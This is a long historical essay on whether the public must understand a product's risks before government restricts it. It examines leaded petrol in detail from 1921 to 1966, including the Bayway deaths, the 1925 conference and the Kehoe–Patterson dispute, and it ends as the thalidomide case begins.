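# Public understanding of risk before regulation: leaded petrol, thalidomide and furniture flame retardants

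## The question and how it can be tested

Governments restrict products that harm people, including medicines, fuels and chemicals in household goods, and some now restrict technologies that collect personal data. Scholars, officials and campaigners disagree about whether the public must understand the harm a product or technology may be causing before government acts. Some think it must, because a restriction that citizens do not understand lacks their consent. Others think officials and scientists should step in once they have good reason to, since ordinary people have no means of noticing many harms. The dispute continues over surveillance, which mostly happens out of sight of the people it affects.

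Three products from the twentieth century give the question some history to work on.

From the early 1920s, companies added tetraethyl lead (TEL) to petrol to stop engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel in a cylinder. Car exhaust spread the lead through the air. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, links lead exposure to lower intelligence in children and to heart disease and early death in adults.

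Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many women took it for severe morning sickness (Warsh, 2018, *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science*). It caused serious birth defects in children whose mothers took it in early pregnancy.

Flame retardants are chemicals that furniture makers put into the foam of sofas and chairs, largely to meet a 1975 Californian flammability standard, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117). One of the most common, pentaBDE, builds up in people and wildlife.

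### Hazard, risk and proof

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Its risk is how likely and how bad the harm is at the exposure people get. *Hazard vs. Risk*, a short explainer from the European Food Safety Authority, gives the example of a shark, which is a hazard in the sea and a risk to someone swimming with it. People often agree that something is a hazard but disagree about how great the risk is. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison, so the argument over leaded petrol was about how much lead a mechanic or a passer-by would take in.

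Latent harm appears long after exposure, or only as a shift in averages, so no victim can see its cause. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, people underestimate the danger of cigarettes because smokers fall ill long after they start, and because of stories about a relative who smoked until 85 and died peacefully. Such family stories rarely include the smokers who died young.

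The burden of proof determines whether a product's maker must show that it is safe or its critics must show that it is dangerous. In the United States, a company must show that a new prescription medicine is safe and effective, but many vitamin pills and other dietary supplements can go on sale without their makers notifying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law still requires supplements to be safe, but the FDA usually has to find problems after people have started taking them.

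Pre-market approval is a rule that a product may not be sold until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it. In the United States, shampoo does not need this approval, but most colourings used in it do. Approval is a stronger demand than responsibility, because a firm can be responsible for a product, and pay for the harm it does, without having had to prove anything before the first sale. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first Principles for Consumer Product Safety in December 2025, and that they place primary responsibility on businesses.

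### The two views

On the comprehension-first view, the public should understand a technology's risks before government restricts it. Adults who will live with a restriction and lose the product's benefits are entitled to weigh those benefits against the risks themselves. If a government substitutes its judgement for theirs, they have less obligation to obey its rule. The practical argument is that people defend rules whose purpose they understand and resent the others. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, predicted "formidable push-back" against new privacy law from consumers as well as industry, because consumers might lose free services or pay more. It preferred education, social norms and public pressure to top-down law.

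People with no special attachment to markets make similar arguments. One witness before Canadian MPs asked for public campaigns like the old ones on nuclear safety and fire, and wanted legislators to make laws slowly (openparliament.ca). Another speaker, in a discussion of security measures, thought the public could learn what the measures do only through open debate about what information the authorities gather (openparliament.ca).

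On the expert-first view, qualified officials and scientists may restrict a hazard before the public understands it, because exposure continues while understanding spreads. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, gave an early version of this warning in an April 1925 speech. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be nearly universal "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Henderson saw the issue as whether government would follow scientific advice or commercial interest.

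Third Bit's *Regulation Works* (2026), a chapter written for software engineers, argues that "consumers cannot evaluate risks they cannot observe". A patient cannot tell how readily a sedative crosses the placenta, and a driver cannot work out how likely a suspension design is to roll the car. On this account, markets respond well to what buyers can judge, such as price and styling, and badly to hazards that take technical skill and years of data to find. Public Seminar's *Consumer protection* (2024) complains that the American government has moved from overseeing products to informing consumers, leaving them much of a job the state used to do.

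Buyers need not observe a hazard themselves if they can hire or trust somebody who does. Econlib, an economics reference site, calls such people and firms "knowers", and its examples include the magazine *Consumer Reports* and the testing company Underwriters' Laboratories. Relying on them works well for kettles and wiring but less well for latent harm, because testers find only what they think to test for. It also gives limited support to the comprehension-first view, because a buyer who relies on a safety mark leaves the understanding to an expert, although a private one whom the buyer is free to ignore.

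Many people agree with parts of each view. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies of hazards, recommends that governments act on early warnings before scientists have full proof, and that they use lay and local knowledge in their decisions. It also criticises decisions that a few people made on behalf of many.

History can test only part of this claim. If "must" means that government cannot act effectively until the public understands the risk, one clear case of effective action without public understanding refutes it. If "must" means that government ought not to act until then, no case can refute the claim, though cases can show the harm that waiting would have done or that acting early did. Selection bias is also a problem, because famous precedents tend to be hazards that turned out to be real, and restrictions that experts imposed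 needlessly leave fewer victims to write about. The European Environment Agency tried to meet this objection by reviewing 88 alleged false alarms, and it confirmed that four were false. That is some reassurance, but the agency was defending precaution at the time, and the result depends heavily on what a reviewer counts as a false alarm.

### Hearing, comprehending, worrying and consenting

A writer who claims that "the public knew" about a hazard may mean that people had heard of it, understood it, were concerned about it or consented to it. Understanding means knowing that the hazard exists, roughly how it causes harm and that one is exposed to it. Concern means worrying about it or wanting something done. Consent means accepting it with a fair idea of what one is accepting and a real chance to refuse.

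People can hear about a risk without understanding it. In June 1954 the polling firm Gallup asked Americans whether they had recently heard or read that smoking may cause lung cancer, and 90% had. But only 39% thought that smoking was one of the causes, while 29% thought it was not and 32% had no opinion. The first figure alone could make the danger seem like common knowledge.

More news does not reliably close the gap. *How did beliefs and perceptions about e-cigarettes change after national news coverage* reports a survey of 352 people, taken after American doctors reported an outbreak in 2019 of lung injuries among people who vaped. The 78% who knew of the story rated e-cigarettes as riskier, relative to cigarettes, than the others did. Yet they were no more likely to believe that vaping damages the lungs, even though the story was about lung injuries. Only 76 people had missed the news,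 so the survey could have overlooked a small difference, but concern seems to have outpaced understanding.

People can also worry about the wrong hazard. Third Bit gives the example of video games. American senators began holding hearings on violent games in 1993, and the alarm lasted for years, although large studies that followed players over time found no meaningful link to real violence. Meanwhile, games companies were selling children "loot boxes", randomised rewards bought with real money, which Belgium banned in 2018. An official who judged the size of the hazard by the level of public concern would have regulated the wrong thing.

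Consent is the hardest of the four to establish. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that American and European privacy law ends up permitting "whatever people will tolerate", and people tolerate a great deal that nobody asked them about. The article describes a ratchet in which each tolerated intrusion makes the next one seem normal.

Buying a product is also poor evidence that the buyer has consented to its risks. In a 1999 Gallup poll, 95% of Americans called smoking harmful, so lack of understanding was no longer the obstacle. Yet 76% of the smokers wanted to give up, 85% said they would not start if they had their time again, and about seven in ten had begun by the age of 18. Buyers may also assume that somebody has checked the product. *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* reports a survey of 678 American smokers in 2009, the year the FDA gained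 power over tobacco. Nearly half thought the government had tested their brand. Someone who buys on that belief is trusting an inspector more than accepting a risk.

### Evidence about what a past public knew

Historians cannot interview the motorists of 1924, so they rely on what people printed, wrote and bought, and on how they answered surveys. Each kind of source can be misleading in a different way.

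Newspapers are the easiest source to count. In a Quebec class action that came to trial in 2012, tobacco companies argued that smokers had always known the dangers, and two historians supported them with thousands of press clippings. Court rules required the historians to file the whole collection. The students who gathered it had also copied cigarette advertisements, so outsiders could see what else smokers had been reading. *The ‘common knowledge’ of Quebecers* (Callard, 2015) sorts 9,765 items published in four French-language dailies between 1950 and 1989. They included 3,521 tobacco advertisements and 2,830 items that touched on health, 144 of which denied the danger or cast doubt on it. Health items became the majority only after 1985.

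The judge, Brian Riordan, gave the historians' opinion on public knowledge no weight. Riordan wrote that they had measured only media attention: "That is not knowledge. That is exposure." Callard belongs to an anti-smoking organisation and sorted the items alone, without weighing their prominence or length, so the exact totals are open to question, but Riordan's objection holds whatever they are. South Korea's Supreme Court, by contrast, inferred from dozens of media reports that smokers and society at large recognised the risks. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on that ruling, objects that many smokers start as children, when it is far from clear that they understand the danger.

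Polls come closer to showing what people thought, but they exist only from the 1930s, when modern polling began, and only on subjects pollsters thought to raise. They cannot record opinion about a side effect that nobody had yet discovered. Answers also depend on how people understood the question. Gallup found that 60% of Americans called smoking harmful in 1949, but its own analysts caution that those respondents probably had a milder sort of harm in mind than people do now.

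Letters to officials show what people felt strongly enough to write about, and often what led them to write. Warsh read 122 of the letters that Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had kept thalidomide off the American market, received in July and August 1962. Women wrote 71% of them, and many correspondents enclosed the newspaper or magazine article that had prompted them. The letters are good evidence of how these people felt after the story broke, but no evidence of what they knew a month earlier.

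British ministers counted the letters they received about leaded petrol, but a campaign can change such counts considerably. One department received 82 letters in the first four months of 1982. The total surprised the Labour MP Jim Marshall, who still insisted in Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary debates, that there was "immense public concern". The Department of the Environment received 75 letters between 1 January and 24 May, three-quarters of them from MPs. The Campaign for Lead-Free Air then asked its supporters to write, and in Hansard's *Petrol lead content* the minister reported 130 more letters within weeks, mostly from members of the public. In Hansard (1983), another minister described such letters as "inspired by" the campaign. The people who signed them still took the trouble to write, though a sceptic can discount the letters because they were prompted. A low count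 before the campaign may only mean that nobody had suggested writing.

Labels show what a maker or a government chose to tell buyers. According to Brookings (2016), Louis Brandeis, the American lawyer and later Supreme Court justice, thought a century ago that it was useless merely to file facts with a government office, because knowledge had to be "actually brought home" to buyers in large type. But buyers may not read even large type. Parman (2017), in *Regulation of Markets*, describes an experiment in which Viscusi, Magat and Huber gave people bottles of bleach and drain cleaner with safety warnings of different sizes or none, then observed whether the better-informed people took better precautions. Historians cannot run that experiment on past buyers, so an old label proves that a warning existed but not that anyone took it in.

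Sales are the weakest guide to public understanding of risk. Between 1944 and 1974, the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40% and 45% in Gallup's polls, even though the share who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from 41% in January 1954 to 70% in 1972. Sales are even less informative when buyers have little choice, as when a motorist's local pumps sell only leaded petrol, or when a state's flammability standard determines what goes into the foam of a family's new sofa.

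## Leaded petrol from 1921 to 1966: public alarm, expert reassurance and forgetting

### Engine knock and a name without lead in it

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. More compression gets more work from each gallon but also heats the mixture, and past a certain point some of it ignites by itself before the flame reaches it. The driver hears a rattle, which engineers call knock. It wastes power and damages the engine, according to Sutton's *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*, and in 1921 the American car industry had no good remedy for it.

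In December of that year Thomas Midgley, who ran fuel research at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of TEL in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock. The compound breaks down in the heat of the cylinder into fine particles of lead oxide, which slow the reactions that make the mixture ignite early. Most of the lead then leaves with the exhaust. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005), a penny's worth treated a gallon, and Midgley calculated in March 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

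Midgley knew that other substances also stopped knock. In October 1921 he drove a test car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, objected that replacing petrol with alcohol would take more than half of America's farmland, but a blend would have replaced only part of the petrol. Kovarik (2003), in *ETHYL*, an earlier paper with the same short title, estimates that a blend with 20% alcohol would have used about nine per cent of the country's grain and sugar crops. That is still far more material than a few grams of lead, so the companies had a commercial reason to choose lead. In 1925 they would deny that they had any alternative.

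Kettering named the product "Ethyl". The compound does contain ethyl groups, but the name left out "lead", the word buyers would recognise. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection, write that the companies kept "lead" out of the firm's name and sales literature to avoid alarming people. Federal officials went along with this. In November 1923 a superintendent at the US Bureau of Mines explained that staff were leaving the word out even of internal letters because, if one leaked, "lead" was "apt to prejudice somewhat against its use". *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, takes this exchange from government archives and reproduces a 1927 magazine advertisement for Ethyl that never mentions lead. The companies' avoidance of the word suggests that they thought ordinary motorists knew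 enough about lead to be put off buying the product.

Scientists had raised the alarm before the fuel went on sale. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. A colleague there wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them refused, arguing that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, who headed the service, asked the chemical company DuPont, a part-owner of GM, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley answered that GM had given the matter serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", but he was confident that nobody would be able to detect lead in the average street.

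GM began selling leaded petrol in February 1923. It then paid the Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, and Rosner and Markowitz show how the terms of that contract tightened. The agreement of September 1923 left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM wanted to comment on manuscripts before publication. In August GM, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to make and market the additive. Ethyl asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", which gave it a veto over government research. In July 1924, more than three months before the bureau released its preliminary findings, a GM scientist had told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger.

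### Bayway and the bans

In the last week of October 1924, men making TEL at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, across the harbour from New York City, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Rosner and Markowitz report that five of the plant's 49 workers died and 35 others suffered severe poisoning. Poisoning was likely because workers had to open the reaction vessels between stages and press half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots, breathing the vapour. DuPont engineers had visited in September and thought the precautions "grossly inadequate", but Standard's managers dismissed their warnings.

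Before the deaths at Bayway, workers had died at GM's plant in Dayton and DuPont's in Deepwater, New Jersey, but no one outside the companies had connected the cases. Kovarik puts the toll across the three sites at 17 or more. Deepwater workers called the building where they made TEL the "House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects.

It is unclear how much the Bayway men understood the danger. Reporters found that workers called the product "loony gas" and gave mock farewells and funerals to men who volunteered for the better-paid jobs in the TEL section. But the county prosecutor was satisfied that many did not know the risk they were taking. The father of the first man to die said the plant's doctors had told his son that the work would not hurt him and that he would have to get used to it. These accounts are consistent if the men knew that something in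 the building was harming people but company doctors had told them not to worry. New Jersey's labour commissioner had heard nothing about the danger.

City and state officials then banned the sale of leaded petrol. The histories all include New York City and Philadelphia but differ on the states. Rosner and Markowitz name New York, Kovarik names New Jersey, and both mention other states without listing them. Most of the bans were short, but New York City's lasted more than three years. New Jersey also shut down the Bayway plant.

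Officials banned the fuel before there was any expert finding on exhaust fumes. They acted because workers had died from a concentrated form of a chemical that motorists were buying diluted about a thousand to one. The deaths were therefore weak evidence about the risk to passers-by, as the companies immediately pointed out. An advocate of the expert-first view would expect a quick ban like this from a frightened public, but it also turned out to be the safer policy.

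### What newspaper readers learned

Later accounts by people close to the industry describe a newspaper panic. A 1961 biography of Kettering by his niece describes "hysteria" and "wild stories". In 1983, a historian of the Ethyl Corporation complained of sensational publicity. Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, set out to study a case of sensationalism at its worst but concluded that the papers had reported the affair fairly well.

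Standard Oil at first would not tell reporters what the substance was. One of its supervisors told them that the victims "probably went insane because they worked too hard". The company's consulting physician thought nothing should be said about the matter, "in the public interest". Newspapers guessed at ethylene and ethyl chloride. The next day Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist whose prediction of gradual poisoning appears in the previous section, identified the compound as tetraethyl lead. He also made a serious mistake, telling reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among people nearby. He believed this because GM had once described to him a plan to carry pure TEL in a second tank. Within days he corrected himself and described a slower danger, in which exhaust would leave lead dust on the streets and people would breathe it daily.

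Midgley met reporters in New York on 30 October. He poured a liquid he presented as TEL over his hands, sniffed at a bottle of it, and blamed the injuries on careless workers. He did not mention that he had taken a long holiday in Florida early in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. Two days later the *New York Times* reported the Bureau of Mines' findings on exhaust under a headline that began "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas".

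Kovarik collected 124 articles that seven New York newspapers published between 27 October 1924 and 20 January 1926. Three people measured how many inches of text came from each kind of source, such as a company, a university scientist or a state official, and converted the inches into words to allow for differences in type. Each measured at least 20 articles that another had also measured. These overlapping articles made up over 30% of the total, and agreement on them was 84.4% and 85.9%.

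The *Times* printed 51 articles and the *New York World* 24, but the *World*'s were more than twice as long. The *Times* took 36% of its text from industry and 17% from university scientists, while the *World* took 26% from industry and 42% from university scientists. Kovarik also found the phrase "loony gas" in only 12 of the 124 headlines, two of them in the *World*, the paper that executives accused of coining it.

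These figures are stronger evidence against the charge of a press campaign than against the charge of sensationalism. They show whose words filled the columns, but an article can quote a company at length and still frighten people. Kovarik found no trace of a cartoon that one historian described, in which Ethyl squeezes blood from the public, but he found a series in the *New York Journal* that showed insane people in straitjackets. The sample also covers only the city nearest to the deaths, though news agencies carried hundreds of reports around the country.

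Still, an attentive New Yorker could have learned a good deal. In May 1925 the *World* ran a long feature in which Henderson estimated that traffic would drop 300 pounds of lead a day on Fifth Avenue. Midgley did not dispute the figure but said that the dust would wash away. Readers of that article knew that the hazard existed, roughly how it might cause harm and that people on the pavement would breathe the dust, which comes close to public comprehension as the previous section defines it. They did not know that Ethyl could veto the bureau's research, or that GM had tested other cures for knock. The newspapers consulted a scientific publication only once in 15 months. Reporters quoted Midgley denying that substitutes existed and his opponents insisting that they must. Midgley's own papers, which any large library held, would have shown the reporters that substitutes did exist.

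### The conference of 20 May 1925

By early 1925 several prominent scientists had attacked the Bureau of Mines study. Cecil Drinker, a Harvard professor who edited an industrial health journal, told the bureau's chief investigator, R. R. Sayers, that the study was inadequate. Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the investigators had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street.

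Sayers asked Emery Hayhurst, a respected industrial hygienist at the Ohio health department, for help. Hayhurst wrote an editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* declaring that reports from health officers confirmed the "complete safety" of leaded petrol for the public. The journal printed it unsigned, so readers took it for the journal's own judgement. Hayhurst was then a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, and was also advising the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group that opposed the fuel. When the group drafted its criticisms, he secretly passed them to the government so that officials could prepare a reply.

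Pressure for an independent inquiry continued, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Needleman and Gee date it to 24 May, but the Surgeon General's committee (1926), which resulted from the conference, gives 20 May. More than a hundred people attended, including a dozen reporters. Many had expected several days of discussion that would cover alternatives to lead, but the organisers ruled alternatives out of order and the meeting finished in under seven hours.

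Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation argued that the health question could not be considered alone. He said the country's progress depended on oil and motors, and that after a decade of research the industry had received an "apparent gift of God" that would save fuel. He asked whether it should give this up because some animals had died in experiments. Kettering told the meeting that no other additive could do the job on the scale required. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau replied to Howard that TEL had been no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed and the 149 it had poisoned.

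Robert Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati and medical consultant to the industry, said that nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". He promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard from exhaust fumes, the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment". This put the whole burden of proof on the critics, who feared harm that would take years to appear.

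Henderson wanted the burden of proof reversed. He had written to Sayers that the authorities had always refused to prohibit a substance until it had killed a number of people, and that in future makers should have to prove a substance harmless before it went into general use. He doubted that the public's alarm would last long enough to bring this about. "Perhaps if leaded gasoline kills enough people soon enough to impress the public", he had said in April, Congress would pass a law, but he thought the poisoning would more likely come on too slowly for that. Hamilton told the meeting that a factory could supervise its workers, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" According to a GM researcher who overheard her in the corridor, she also called Kettering a murderer.

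Perhaps the most telling evidence came from a doctor who had treated 39 men after Bayway. Some had no symptoms, and he found nothing wrong when he examined them, but there was lead in their stools. He inferred that many other people might have absorbed lead without anyone noticing, and wanted leaded petrol withheld until there was conclusive proof that it was not poisonous.

Most of the public health specialists disagreed with him. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that the death and illness statistics of large cities gave a health commissioner no reason to ban the fuel. Hayhurst argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings by then. This was a reasonable test for a fast poison but almost useless for latent harm, because nobody was measuring the effects of a small daily dose over many years, and city statistics would not have shown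 them.

Some of the reassuring experts were less sure in private. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the fuel for the Ethyl Corporation, wrote to Sayers that he was convinced there was "some hazard" and asked him to keep the remark confidential. Hayhurst told Sayers he agreed with a colleague that lead had no business in the human body, but said that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. He was entitled to that opinion, but voters could judge as well as any hygienist how much risk a country should accept for the sake of industry. Readers of his editorial took his opinion as a scientific finding of safety.

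### The study of 252 men

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. According to the committee's report, sales stopped on 5 May, before the conference, but Rosner and Markowitz write that the company announced the halt at the close of the meeting. Seven men sat on the committee, most of them professors at leading universities, and none of the histories suggests that Ethyl was paying any of them. The Surgeon General did not invite Henderson or Hamilton to join. One member, David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's medical school, had told the conference that the hazard was "perfectly clearly shown".

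J. P. Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, and his team did most of the work in a single autumn and reported to the committee on 19 December 1925, although Needleman and Gee call it a seven-month study. The team examined 252 men in and around Dayton and Cincinnati, where drivers had been using leaded petrol longer than anywhere else. They looked for physical signs of lead poisoning, measured the lead in each man's faeces and counted stippled red blood cells, which have dark specks that can indicate lead. One physician took each man's work history and gave him a random number, and the others did not know which group he belonged to.

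The table combines the committee's figures for lead in faeces with the stippling results from a draft that Kovarik reproduces.

| Group | Men | With stippled red cells | With over 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash in faeces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 | 12% | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 12% | 2% |
| Garage workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 | 24% | 6% |
| Garage workers handling leaded petrol | 57 | 46% | 15% |
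| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 93% | 83% |

The drivers showed no sign that leaded petrol had affected them, but garage workers who handled it had stippled cells about twice as often as those who did not. The committee thought the fuel was probably responsible. Nobody in the first four groups had clear symptoms of lead poisoning, though some of the factory workers did. The committee concluded that, for the time being, its findings did not justify a ban on leaded petrol, as long as proper regulations governed how people used it.

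The study covered only adult men, typically exposed for about two years, so it did not show how leaded petrol would affect children or people who breathed traffic fumes all their lives. The sample was also small. If 134 men use or handle leaded petrol and none falls visibly ill, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of illness at about 3 in 134, or one man in 45. That would be a very large number of people if half the country were driving on the fuel. Leake's team also found lead dust on the floors of garages that had never handled leaded petrol, so the 21 "unleaded" garage workers were absorbing lead too, and comparing the others with them made the fuel look safer than it was.

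The committee's evidence on street exposure came from an experiment by the Ethyl Corporation's own laboratory. An engine run for 1,000 hours seemed to retain 70% of the lead, which suggested that little would reach the air. Kovarik argues that this could be true only of a fairly new engine, because deposits build up for a while, after which about as much lead must come out as goes in. Independent scientists who measured street air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had assumed.

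The committee members knew that their study was limited. Edsall worried in December that they would be presenting "a half-baked report". In the final text, they admitted that they had studied few men for a comparatively short time and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease. They urged that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked Congress for money to continue it. They left out a recommendation by one member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, to search intensively for additives with less poisonous metals or none. Newspapers reported the call for more research alongside the main conclusion, so the caveats were public. Congress paid for no further study, and the Public Health Service never carried one out.

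The Ethyl Corporation announced that the committee had vindicated it and resumed sales in the spring of 1926. The public had been concerned and partly informed, and its concern had led to several bans, a national conference and a year without the product. The committee's seven scientists then reached a cautious finding, which people who wanted to sell the fuel repeated without the caution. This case is awkward for the expert-first view, because a qualified panel ended a restriction that public alarm had brought about. Supporters of that view can correctly reply that Henderson and Hamilton were also experts and were right, but an outsider in 1925 could not easily tell which experts to trust, and Hayhurst had made it harder by hiding who paid him.

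This episode supports the comprehension-first view less than it might seem to. Public concern depended on the news, and coverage fell sharply after the conference. New Yorkers who had followed the story partly understood the danger, but they had no organisation or routine to raise the question again in five or ten years, when there might be something to measure.

### One laboratory decides what is normal

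In 1926 the Public Health Service recommended a limit of three cubic centimetres of TEL per gallon, and Ethyl accepted it. The agreement relieved the government of pressure to write the binding regulations that the committee had asked for. Ethyl also agreed to a label reading "Contains lead (tetraethyl) and is to be used as a motor fuel only", which stayed on American petrol pumps for decades. The label disclosed the lead, which the brand name left out, and warned people against cleaning with the fuel, but it did not mention breathing the exhaust.

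Kehoe took over the research. He wrote that the government need not repeat such studies at public expense and that the industry should pay for them under the Public Health Service's supervision. GM, DuPont and Ethyl gave $130,000 to set up a laboratory in Cincinnati, named after Kettering. Kehoe directed it and was also a professor at the university and Ethyl's medical director. A Public Health Service official later called it "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the research on a medical question.

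Kehoe's early studies compared men who worked directly with TEL to men in other jobs at the same plant, whom he called unexposed. He found lead in the excreta of both groups and reasoned that, since everybody seemed to carry some lead, its presence was natural and could not be a sign of poisoning. Henderson, Edsall and others objected that fumes reached everyone in the plant, so Kehoe had no unexposed group for comparison.

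An invented example shows how lead absorbed by a comparison group can hide most of an effect. Suppose that people with no industrial exposure excrete 10 units of lead a day, men who handle TEL excrete 50, and men elsewhere in the plant excrete 40. Suppose also that 5% of people have tremors for unrelated reasons, and that every 2 units of lead above 10 add one percentage point to that rate. Tremors will then affect 25% of the handlers and 20% of the other men in the plant. An investigator who compares 40 men from each group finds tremors in 10 handlers and 8 "unexposed" men. The difference could easily be chance, and he reports no effect. Had he compared the handlers with 40 men from a place without industrial lead, he would have found only 2 men with tremors in the comparison group, and 10 against 2 is hard to attribute to chance.

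According to Needleman and Gee, Kehoe eventually accepted the criticism and looked for people far from any factory. He chose a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers' food, utensils and excreta, which he took as confirmation that lead in the body was natural. But the utensils were a manufactured source of lead, so the villagers were not a natural baseline either. In the invented example, this is like replacing a comparison group at 40 units with one at 25 and treating 25 as the natural level.

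Kehoe concluded from this work that people absorb lead naturally, that the body has ways of coping with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold and that the public was far below that threshold. To find the threshold, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years and noted when a physical examination found something wrong. This gave a threshold of 80 µg/dl of lead in the blood for adults, and 60 µg/dl became the threshold for children. Even if the experiments were sound, they showed only the level at which a doctor could detect harm. Such an examination would not detect a small loss of intelligence across millions of children.

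Official bodies repeated the reassurance. In Britain, a Ministry of Health committee on ethyl petrol completed its inquiry in 1930 and found no reason to prohibit the fuel. In the United States, a 1936 Federal Trade Commission order forbade competitors to criticise Ethyl's product, declaring it "entirely safe to the health of" motorists and the public. The order applied only to commerce, so campaigners could still speak in political forums, but rival fuel companies had the strongest motive to tell drivers about lead and the money to do it. By then at least 70% of American petrol contained the additive and every major brand but one sold it, so motorists who worried about lead had few alternatives.

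Within a generation, the dispute of the 1920s was largely forgotten. Company memoirs from the 1940s onwards described a brilliant invention and an unfair press, and historians repeated this account, often without reading the newspapers. Even in the family of Joseph Leslie, a Bayway worker, most relatives believed he had died in 1924. He lived for 40 years in a psychiatric hospital, and only his wife, and later his son, knew. None of the lawyers who went to court over lead in petrol in 1974 had heard of the earlier controversy. In 1984 the *New York Times* described Chicago's ban on leaded petrol as the first of its kind, although the paper had reported New York's own ban 60 years before.

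### Typical lead and natural lead

The challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead that forms as uranium decays in meteorites, but his samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair. He had to invent much stricter ways of keeping a laboratory clean before he could get a reliable measurement. He then saw that earlier investigators had mistaken the contamination around them for the natural level of lead.

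In 1965 Patterson published this argument in a medical journal, the *Archives of Environmental Health*. He pointed out that the level of lead in an ordinary American was typical, meaning that most people had about that much, but that this did not show it was natural, meaning the level people would have if nobody had mined and burned lead. Surveys of living people could not settle the question because everyone surveyed had been exposed to the contamination. He estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. A later review, *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025), gives a range of 100 to 2,600 times for leaded petrol at its peak, and Patterson's estimate is well within that range.

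His distinction undid Kehoe's main inference. In the invented example, the people with no industrial exposure excreted 10 units a day, and even Kehoe's critics would have accepted them as a fair comparison group. If the natural level was a fraction of one unit, those people were also carrying a large load of lead from pots, pipes, paint and traffic, and nobody had examined a population without that load. Patterson concluded that Americans in general were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". This went beyond his measurements, since a thousandfold increase in a substance is a good reason to suspect harm but is not evidence of illness. Evidence about children's school performance came in the following decade.

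The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing the article so that others could face and demolish it. In June 1966 he testified at hearings on air pollution held by a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie of Maine. He said that his investigations had given "definitive results" and that leaded petrol was not a public health problem, so the senators had no need to consider alternatives. He had given much the same answer in Washington 41 years earlier, but now he had decades of his own research to cite.

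Patterson attacked how that research had come about, telling the senators that when public health agencies work with industry to decide whether the public is in danger, it is "a direct abrogation and violation" of their duties. Oil company men on his institute's board of visitors pressed his dean to dismiss him. He kept his post but lost research funding, and had to find other sponsors before he could measure lead in Arctic ice and the deep sea. The older layers there held far less lead than the recent ones.

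## Thalidomide from 1957 to 1968: a hazard that patients could not have seen

While Kehoe's laboratory was assuring Americans that lead in petrol did them no harm, a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sleeping pill that it advertised as completely safe. Motorists in the 1920s at least knew that lead was a poison, but people who took thalidomide had no such reason to worry, and neither did their doctors for most of the four years it was on sale in West Germany.

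### A sleeping pill without an overdose

Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in October 1957 under the name Contergan, and Germans could buy it without a prescription. The usual sleeping pills of the time, barbiturates, were addictive and could kill in overdose, but thalidomide seemed to have neither fault. It also relieved nausea, so doctors gave it to women with morning sickness. According to Vargesson (2015), *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies distributed it in 46 countries. They also gave doctors free samples to pass on, which is one reason nobody will ever know how many women took the drug.

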